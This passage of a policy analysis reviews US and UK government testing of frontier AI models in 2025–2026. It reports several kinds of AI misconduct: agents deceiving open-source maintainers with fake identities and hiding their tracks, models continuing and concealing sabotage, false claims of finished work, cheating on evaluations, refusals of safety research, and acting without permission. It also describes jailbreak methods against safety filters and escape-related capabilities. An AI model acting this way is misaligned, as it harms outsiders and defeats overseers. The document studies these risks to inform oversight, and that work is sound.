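Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the K3 result as proof of American leadership, as he had the DeepSeek result. It is reasonable to suspect the evaluations of bias, since the White House asked for them and the center answers to a secretary who wants to sell American AI abroad. But a finding that American models lead is poor evidence of bias, because independent testers find the same. By Epoch AI's index, American developers had built every frontier model since 2023. A better test of bias is whether the center reports results that are awkward for its political superiors.

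CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro usually cost less than its American rival, which undercut the September 2025 message that an American model did the same work for less. It also reported that public hijacking attacks never worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, after a year in which politicians had used DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking as an argument against Chinese models in general. CAISI took care to test GLM-5.2 fairly. Its staff first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure they were running the model properly, and they used the company's own prompt for the mathematics questions, without which scores were 5% to 10% lower.

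The center's choice of emphasis shows signs of politics. Setting eight months against two made DeepSeek look more boastful than it was. The center has also published safeguard tests mainly for Chinese models, with American ones as the standard of comparison, and the public learns little about how American models fail. Yet the 2026 evaluations no longer measured agreement with Party talking points, the one test of Chinese models that the White House had described in detail. A center following political instructions would probably not have dropped that test first.

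The series also includes some public figures on American models, which have mattered more since June 2026, when the center's other results largely stopped appearing. For the GLM-5.2 and K3 comparisons, the center ran American models with their outer filters switched off, a version that ordinary customers cannot get. The companies must have agreed to this, so they were still cooperating with the center while it was publishing evaluations of their Chinese competitors.

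## Testing US models before release: the US center

The center can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees. It signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### The agreements with five companies

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* only outlines the terms. As under the 2024 agreements, the center may test the companies' models before release, assess them again afterward, and do research with the developers. NIST added that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk took this to mean the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not explain what had changed in them.

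The new agreements support testing in classified environments, where testers could ask about real pathogens or military networks instead of the harmless stand-ins that the UK institute used. But the results would probably be classified too, so the public may learn less as the tests become more realistic.

According to NIST, developers also "frequently" give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST did not name these developers.

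Experts from other agencies may take part in the tests. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that the center set up in November 2024, before its name changed, and still convenes. The group lets the center's small staff draw on specialists it could not hire, as the center had already done for the o1 tests.

NIST listed three purposes for the agreements: sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements", and keeping the government informed about AI abilities and international competition. In 2024 it promised that the center would work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The May 2026 announcement doesn't mention the UK institute, although the center and the institute tested Kimi K3 together that July.

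Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build general-purpose models but are not among the five companies. NIST did not say whether the center had approached them. The center can still test their open-weight models after release, as it does with Chinese ones. Google DeepMind's signature filled the largest gap in the center's coverage. The center was catching up with the UK institute, which was already testing Google's models in its first year.

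### More than 40 evaluations

NIST also announced in May that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that remained unreleased. Some outlets wrongly reported that it had published that many. By then the center had published reports on two American models, both in 2024, and three reports on Chinese models. Even if all five count toward the total, at least 36 evaluations have no public report.

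NIST's total probably excludes the Chinese models, because NIST was describing work under the agreements with American developers. It did not break the total down by company, by risk, or by whether the test came before or after release. It also did not define an evaluation, so the center might count a hacking test and a biology test of one model as one evaluation or two.

The center signed its first agreements 20 months before the announcement, so it completed the 40 evaluations at a rate of about two a month. At that pace, its small staff could hardly have spent several weeks of expert probing on each, so many were probably short and mostly automated. The center has published nothing that would confirm or rule out this inference.

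The unreleased models are the most interesting part of the figure because a company can use a powerful model internally for months, or decide never to sell it, and a test tied to a launch would miss it. The center has evidently seen some of these models, though the 2024 reports gave no sign of this.

### The work of summer 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of what government testers had found in their systems. These accounts are still the most detailed public descriptions of how the center works with American developers.

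OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the center's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The center's staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked it after its release in July. They found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

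The staff first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of other protections in the product. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. They had also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for weaknesses. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

This was good security work, and a benchmark of hijacking attempts would probably have missed the problem because it lay partly in ordinary software and partly in the model. But the center found the flaws after people were already using the product. Early access helped its staff understand the system sooner, but it didn't make the launch safer.

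Anthropic gave both institutes access to its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that look for jailbreaks, before it released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers fooled early versions of the filters with planted text, disguised harmful requests in code, and split them into harmless-looking pieces. They also developed universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, and built software that automatically improves weak attacks. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses and trained its detection systems on others. One universal jailbreak led it to redesign the architecture of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

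The testers had more help than a real attacker would. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the filters' scores, which showed how close each attempt had come to getting past them. In critical periods the testers and the company talked daily. The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had left out such filters, so the government now had more access to safeguards than before.

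Anthropic credited findings on Claude to "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) without separating the American findings from the British ones, so the center's share of that safeguard testing is unknown. Its share is clear for ChatGPT Agent because OpenAI separated the findings and credited the work on biological safeguards to the UK institute.

Companies have a reason to publicize weaknesses they have already fixed, and neither account describes one that a company decided not to fix. The governments offered little to check the companies' accounts against. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) endorses the accounts and sends readers to the companies' websites for details. It describes the center's task as protecting the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers. The UK AI Security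 Institute said its own safeguards work was meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

### What the developers disclosed, model by model

The main public sources on the center's tests of American models are now system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with each major model. The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which have had agreements with the center the longest. The 2025 entries come from the companies' September accounts and the center's DeepSeek report. The 2026 entries come from Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 (*System Card*, 2026) and OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

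| Model | Tested by the US center? | When | Risks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and 4.1 (August 2025) | Yes, with the UK institute | Before and after release | Jailbreaks of the filters | Several weaknesses, which Anthropic used to strengthen the filters |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Yes | Early access before release, attacks after it | Hijacking and takeover of the agent | Two flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day |
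| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Yes | After release; date unknown for a version without refusals | Hacking; biology | Hacking scores in the center's DeepSeek report; baseline for GPT-5.5 in biology |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Yes | Apparently before release | Biology | Listed among the card's biological risk results |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Yes | Before release | Hacking, biology | Stronger at hacking than earlier GPT models; no broad increase in biology |
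| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | No section on the center | – | – | Sections on the UK institute and four private testers |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Unclear | – | – | Outside cyber tests credited to the UK institute in the summary |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Unclear | – | – | "Critical" for cyber risk, by OpenAI's own rating |

Anthropic lists "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI" for Claude Opus 4.6. AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) is a tier of precautions in the company's safety policy, stricter than the one it applied to its leading models at the time. The exercise was therefore relevant to deciding whether the model was dangerous enough in biology to need stronger protection.

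The last clear result from the center dates from April 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed EO 14409, under which security agencies built classified tests of models' cyber abilities, as Liu (2026) explains in *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*. The center may have tested GPT-5.6 under rules that kept the result out of the card, another agency may have done so, or the center may not have tested it at all. The timing fits the first two explanations better than a loss of interest in American models, because that July the center was running American models without their outer filters to compare them with Chinese ones. The missing section in GPT-5.6's card is therefore poor evidence that testing stopped, but it does mean that the public can no longer follow the testing from card to card.

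### GPT-5.5, the fullest recent account

OpenAI gave the center two versions of GPT-5.5 before release, one close to the public version and one that refused fewer requests. The testers thus had a better basis for testing than they had with o1 in 2024. In the hacking tests, the experts probing GPT-5.5 by hand mainly used the launch versions and switched to the less restricted one when they hit a refusal.

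The center found that GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and on a test of finding security flaws. The experts who probed it saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, in finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. GPT-5.5's safety report gives detailed scores from the UK institute, with margins of error, but none from the center. A week or so later, the center's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, included GPT-5.5's scores on all nine of its benchmarks.

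The biology result is harder to interpret. The center worked with other government agencies to test whether GPT-5.5 could give technical help to biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. OpenAI reported that the tests "did not indicate a broad increase" over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. GPT-5 is eight months older, and the comparison doesn't show how much help either model could give. The word "broad" also allows for an increase in some narrower area.

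SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on severe biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. On written tests of expert knowledge, the later of the model's two versions outscored every human expert. The models usually recognized dangerous requests and kept their answers general, but SecureBio did not test systematically whether jailbreaks would change that. It concluded that the help GPT-5.5 might give experts in sophisticated planning remained a critical biosecurity concern. The center's sentence is much more reassuring on its own, but both could be right, since GPT-5 may already have been a great help to an expert.

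OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" risk in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The center's question about experts is closer to the company's next level, "Critical", for models that enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave the center's answer when it kept GPT-5.5 below that level.

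### Loss of control

Since June 2025, no developer's account in the table describes the center testing for loss of control or sabotage. The accounts name hacking, biology, jailbreaks and agent hijacking, in which an outsider makes an agent work against its user. Loss of control concerns a model that deceives its operators or undermines their work without an outsider making it do so. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the center also tested "other national security-relevant domains", so tests for loss of control may have taken place there or in the classified settings.

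Other testers have examined models for deception and sabotage. Apollo Research, a private group that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 before release. According to OpenAI, the model falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. It also beat the human baseline on every difficult sabotage task that had one. But Apollo did not find evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than earlier models. The UK institute tested GPT-5.6 for sabotage of safety research. Anthropic does much of this testing itself. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 included what Anthropic (2025) called its first detailed alignment assessment, which looked for signs of harmful intentions in the model.

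The center's 2024 reports contained no loss-of-control tests, so the renaming did not end a program of them. The closest test in those reports measured how well a model could improve other machine-learning models. OpenAI itself ran tests of that kind on GPT-5.5, and for GPT-5.6 it turned to METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own. By leaving loss of control out of the center's duties, Lutnick changed how its testing might have grown.

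### Chemistry and testing guidance

The 2024 reports left out chemistry, but on 28 October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a February 2025 research agreement between Scale and the center. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said the government had chosen the subject.

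DualChem uses questions that a legitimate chemist might ask, such as how to synthesize a substance, but whose answers could also help someone make something dangerous. Earlier chemistry benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts wrote the DualChem questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The questions are secret, so developers cannot train their models on them.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best models about two-thirds. Their judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts', and they usually answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although researchers had expected them to.

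This finding is more useful for judging safeguards than for judging danger. Sehwag wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. A model's score on written questions cannot show that, because a novice might misunderstand a correct answer or get enough help from a half-right one. Only an uplift study measures the help directly. FedScoop's figures also cover the models as a group, so they do not show which American developer has the weakest safeguards.

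The center has been drafting guidance for both kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers automated tests of language models and agents, and was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST said it was needed because consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible were only beginning to emerge. NIST's draft on uplift studies followed in November. The drafts cover the quickest and slowest kinds of test, and both are voluntary. The center has published no full report on a test of an American model since December 2024, so nobody outside government can tell how closely those tests follow its own advice on transparency.

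### More access, fewer published results

The center has better access to models than it did in 2024. It has agreements with five developers, up from two. It can test unreleased models, attack the filters as well as the model, and bring in other agencies to work on classified questions. If the purpose is for the government to know what American models can do, these are large gains, and most of them came after the center's change of name. The joint work of 2025 also led to repairs, while the 2024 reports showed none.

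Critics can reply that a test protects the public only if someone outside the company and the agencies can see the result and object. The 2024 reports ran to dozens of pages. The GPT-5.5 card describes the center's work in nine sentences, without scores, and OpenAI chose what to include. Companies sometimes include unfavorable findings. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI disclosed that the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing and expected to find more. But such disclosures are also voluntary, and the card includes nothing comparable about the center.

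Garcia and Siegel Singh make a stronger version of this complaint in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). They write that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors that the companies select. "Entirely" is wrong, since two governments tested GPT-5.5, but the claim is much closer to true of the evidence that outsiders can check. They propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to companies, and pay for the work with fees from developers who opt in.

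That would stop a developer from picking a friendly auditor, but developers could still stay out of the scheme. They can also refuse to sign an agreement with the center. However, the center doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests, and it already has the access that a new auditor would have to negotiate. It could answer much of the complaint without a new body by publishing even a short summary of each completed evaluation of a released model, with scores and a comparison to earlier models. It did this for Chinese models several times in 2026.

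## The UK institute's testing since the renaming

Since the UK institute changed its name under a government with different aims, it has published more about American models than before. Until December 2025 it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

On 18 December 2025 the institute published its first public overview of two years of testing, which covered more than 30 frontier systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the aim as cutting through "hype and misinformation". The institute's staff ran most tasks ten times on each model and charted the best score that any model had reached by each date. This line never falls, so it shows what the strongest model could do but not how weaker releases performed.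 AISI did not name models or companies and said it wanted to describe trends, not compare developers.

The best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in late 2023 and about half two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could solve any of its expert-level hacking tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

To measure progress on one scale, AISI staff estimated how long each task would take a human expert, then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. In February 2026 AISI estimated a shorter doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the task length grows nearly threefold at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 and 2^(12/4.7)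 ≈ 5.9). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

These scores also depend on how much effort the testers put in. Two weeks of work on the software around one model raised its hacking score by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version needed about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. The institute often could not train a model further on a task, so its staff thought they might be underestimating the models' abilities.

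The institute published biology results after withholding its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Experts with PhDs scored 38% on its private set of open-ended biology questions. The best models outscored the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher than the experts' score in relative terms.

A study with human participants bears more directly on the question of weapons. Non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some using a frontier model and others only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one person in five succeeded with the internet alone, slightly more than half would have succeeded with the model. But AISI did not give the two success rates, so the practical effect is as uncertain as it was with the US center's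 "12 times" figure for DeepSeek. Writing instructions is also easier than carrying them out. The institute reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, but it left most of those results for later publication.

The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known attack to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse. Getting past those of another model, released six months later, took over seven hours and a new attack. This is progress, but the comparison covers only two models and the category of misuse that companies defend against most heavily. Basic jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

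The institute also tested skills that a model would need to escape human control. One set of tasks covers self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. It includes passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks were simpler than self-replication would be in practice.

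The institute has also checked for sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its staff ran an automated monitor over more than 2,700 records of past tests and found none in which a model wrote about deliberately underperforming. They acknowledged that the monitor could have missed some cases. It would probably not have caught a model that left its plan out of its written reasoning.

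### Hacking tests of named models

In spring 2026 the institute began publishing hacking results for individual American models within weeks of their announcement. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network that the institute later used on Kimi K3. It completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial systems. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. Each attempt was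 limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving at that limit.

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to chance, because no model had finished it before. By then GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the simulations, according to AISI.

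Neither simulation has defenders, so the institute attached the same caveat to this result as it later did to K3's. Its staff planned to add active defenses because tests on undefended networks would soon fail to distinguish the best models. In July the institute also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes the high scores harder to interpret.

### Tests for sabotage

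Kyle had kept loss of control in the remit without naming a team for it. The institute took it up anyway, with a type of test that neither of the 2024 joint reports contained. In November 2025 AISI published tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, where it had chances to sabotage work on the safety of future models, for example by weakening their safeguards, hiding bugs in the tools for overseeing them, or corrupting their training data.

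Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) described the full method in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* and extended it to four models. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. An open refusal is much less dangerous than hidden sabotage because the researchers know they didn't get what they asked for, but it is still a problem for a company that plans to have AI do much of its safety research.

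The institute repeated the exercise in April 2026 with 297 scenarios and four newer Anthropic models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of the four sabotaged the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help.

The results were less reassuring in a new test of whether a model would continue sabotage that was already under way. A separate model wrote a work history in which an AI had begun to sabotage a project. The testers cut the history off at various points and gave it to the model being tested as its own earlier work. A well-behaved model should notice the problem and fix it. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7.

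Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute could not explain the difference. The 65% comes from a small number of cases, and in real use a model would rarely inherit unfinished sabotage, although this could happen where several models share a project.

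When asked, all the models could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the finding of no unprompted sabotage is weaker evidence than it appears.

### The incident of July 2026

Three months later the institute saw serious deception in a test that was not designed to detect it. To compare two simulated networks, its staff ran seven models on them 122 times in total. They had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

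AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces most of the activity to one agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used these to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

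The institute counted 19 such actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are not a general measure of either model, because some agents built on what others had left, and in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by legitimate means. But some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

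The testers had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they were allowed to do on the open internet. OpenAI noted this omission as a possible contributing cause. It is also unclear how far the agents believed that the people they were deceiving were real. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only a watchful person had prevented it.

The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the behavior had begun on 25 July. Its staff had relied on general security monitoring and had no system for watching the agents as they worked. They had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by their own account, did not reconsider this quickly enough. The institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during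 testing* (2026) covered the findings alongside a similar disclosure by another testing organization.

The institute then based a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, on the accident. It simulated difficult hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so Astra could not reach any real system. Astra wrote malicious code for open-source projects outside the task, created fake identities, and made useful contributions first to win the developers' trust.

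The instructions strongly affected how often it did so. According to OpenAI, the institute recorded this behaviour in 60 of 499 attempts (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out access more explicitly. This suggests that a clear instruction would have prevented much of the July incident, though not reliably all of it. Astra often asked the user for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute was still investigating how much this had influenced its behaviour. In the older sabotage tests, Astra never sabotaged safety research and rarely refused to help, so a model can evidently pass those tests and still attack outsiders in pursuit of a goal.

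### Alignment research and grants

Work on loss of control has grown since the renaming. AISI lists regular studies, beginning in April 2025, of "AI control", the methods for limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do. In March 2026 the institute released a test of whether agents can break out of the sealed environments where they run. In July it described how it had attacked the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their internal AI agents. This work requires a kind of access that neither of the 2024 reports describes. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

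The institute also funds outside research on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In February 2026 its Alignment Project chose its first 60 projects, and new partners brought the fund's total to £27 million. Because that total includes partners' money, it overstates what the British government spends on alignment. The fund is still strong evidence that the institute did not drop alignment when it added "Security" to its name.

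No comparable testing by the US center is public. Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other, so the renaming alone cannot explain the difference.

### Persuasion, dependence and bias

AISI has kept Kyle's promise to stop working on bias. None of the posts it listed between the renaming and late October 2026 is about discrimination. It has continued to research how AI affects society, though. Its Human Influence team published one post before the renaming and four between September 2025 and June 2026.

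The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of those who used chatbots had researched election topics with them in the week before the 2024 general election. In a related experiment, people who looked up political issues with AI learned about as much as people who searched the internet themselves, and were no more likely to believe false claims. Another study, published in *Science* in December 2025, measured how far conversations with AI shifted people's political views. Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model to persuade had more effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

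The institute has also studied emotional dependence on AI. In its survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When an AI companion service broke down, posts in an online community of its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many posters described anxiety or other withdrawal symptoms. In 2026 the institute's staff studied models that flatter users and models that conceal that they are AI. A pilot study with a government unit measured how much AI helps people at work.

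These subjects have little to do with national security, so the institute still studies more than the security ministries' concerns. Its research on bias, however, has disappeared.

### Access without a law

The table shows the access that the institute had to leading American models from late 2025.

| Model | What the institute tested | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sabotage of safety research | Before release |
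| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking, sabotage | Before release for the sabotage tests |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Sabotage | Before release |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | Results in OpenAI's safety report |
| GPT-5.6 | Safeguards, sabotage | Results in OpenAI's safety report |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks on outsiders, sabotage, ability to evade monitoring | Results in OpenAI's safety report; short testing time |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Nothing before release, reportedly | Withheld by Anthropic |

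Anthropic and OpenAI have given the institute the most publicly documented access. The institute signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, the same day the US center announced its own agreement with Microsoft. AISI's list includes no test of a named Google model and no partnership with xAI or Meta. The US center has an agreement with xAI, so the British institute no longer has the wider coverage.

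Testers may also get too little time with a model. The institute ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent, and its staff said the limited time had reduced the depth of their analysis. Apollo Research had three days with the same model. According to the Trends Report, the institute's staff reach models through the developer's online service, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version.

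The binding rules Labour promised in 2024 had not changed any of this by autumn 2026. In September 2025 the institute was still describing its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thought frontier developers most urgently needed, and proposed to develop them with industry. A statute could have set how much time testers get and required companies to explain a refusal.

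It is also unclear whether a company can veto publication. The institute has named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in unflattering results. On 28 September it published its own post on Astra, reporting that the model attacked outsiders in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. So companies do not routinely block bad news. But OpenAI had already published the main findings on Astra, and the institute could hardly have kept the July incident quiet once its agents had approached strangers on a public website. Neither case shows what would happen if a company objected to a result that nobody else knew about.

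### Whether dependence narrows the questions

In 2025, Khlaaf worried that a testing body so close to industry and defense would go easy on both. Official language since then partly supports her concern, because it shows that the ministry employing the testers also wants people to use the AI they test. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), released with the Trends Report, presented the institute's work as a way of making AI safe enough to improve public services and support cleaner energy. It also called AI central to "national renewal".

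The criticism is strongest on the decision not to name companies. The Trends Report would have been more useful to a buyer, a journalist or a member of Parliament if it had identified the system whose safeguards failed in ten minutes. The institute had a scientific reason to omit the names, since it wanted to show trends, but the omission also spared a partner embarrassment. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

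Voluntary testing can also discourage companies from sharing their models, a problem that neither the institute nor its critics can easily fix. All the models in the April 2026 sabotage tests came from Anthropic, because it had agreed to an extended collaboration. The public therefore knows more about the faults of Anthropic's models than about those of a company that shares less. Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after the institute published its account of Mythos 5 deceiving strangers. The timing doesn't prove a connection, and Anthropic may have had other reasons, but any company could conclude that it is better off sharing less.

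Much of the institute's work, however, needs no company's permission. Its staff have continued to study persuasion and emotional dependence, which they can do with products that anyone can buy. They also test whether the companies' models would undermine the companies' own safety research, a subject that a tester under the companies' influence would be unlikely to choose. The security agencies do not seem to have steered the institute away from such subjects either. Its work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, has mainly produced advice to help organizations defend themselves.

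The institute's dependence on companies has therefore affected which models it can test, and for how long, more than which questions it asks. Beaumont (2025), writing as the institute's director in *Our 2025 year in review*, said its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. Its testing of American models did accelerate in 2026, but companies still decide where its access ends.

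## Classified tests and unpublished results

American developers also decide how much of their work the government may test, and President Trump left that choice with them when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. But he moved the job of judging the models that are best at hacking to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, and the tests are classified. A week later the press reported that the US center had instructions to stop publishing its own reviews.

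### The order step by step

The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers testing. Trump gave two tasks, with a 60-day deadline, to three officials: the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

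The first task was to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the White House science adviser, CISA and other Pentagon officials. That phrase could mean choosing the threshold or judging each model against it, and commentators have generally taken it to mean both. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company has no right to see why its model passed.

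The second task was to design a voluntary framework. A developer that joins can do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
3. help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

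Press accounts often summarized the second step as government access 30 days before public release. In the order, the period ends when the partners get the model, so the government could have it well before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that gave the government two days of access would still be taking part.

Trump ended the section by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

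NIST, the US center's parent agency, has a minor role in the work. The three lead officials must consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director, when they build the process and the framework. The draft that leaked in May did not include this reference to NIST, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). But the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST about which models are covered, and Trump did not mention the center, which had been testing American models for hacking ability since 2024.

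The threshold also concerns only one severe risk, hacking, so a model that was mediocre at it but could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered. The center's own agreements with developers extend to biology and chemistry, and Trump left them in place. The order therefore narrowed the government's testing only if officials moved people and attention from those agreements to the new arrangement.

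The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the voluntary scheme could miss a danger. Major developers could decline to join, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The report also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would give hackers a new target. Trump provided no new money for the scheme.

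### Why 90 days became 30

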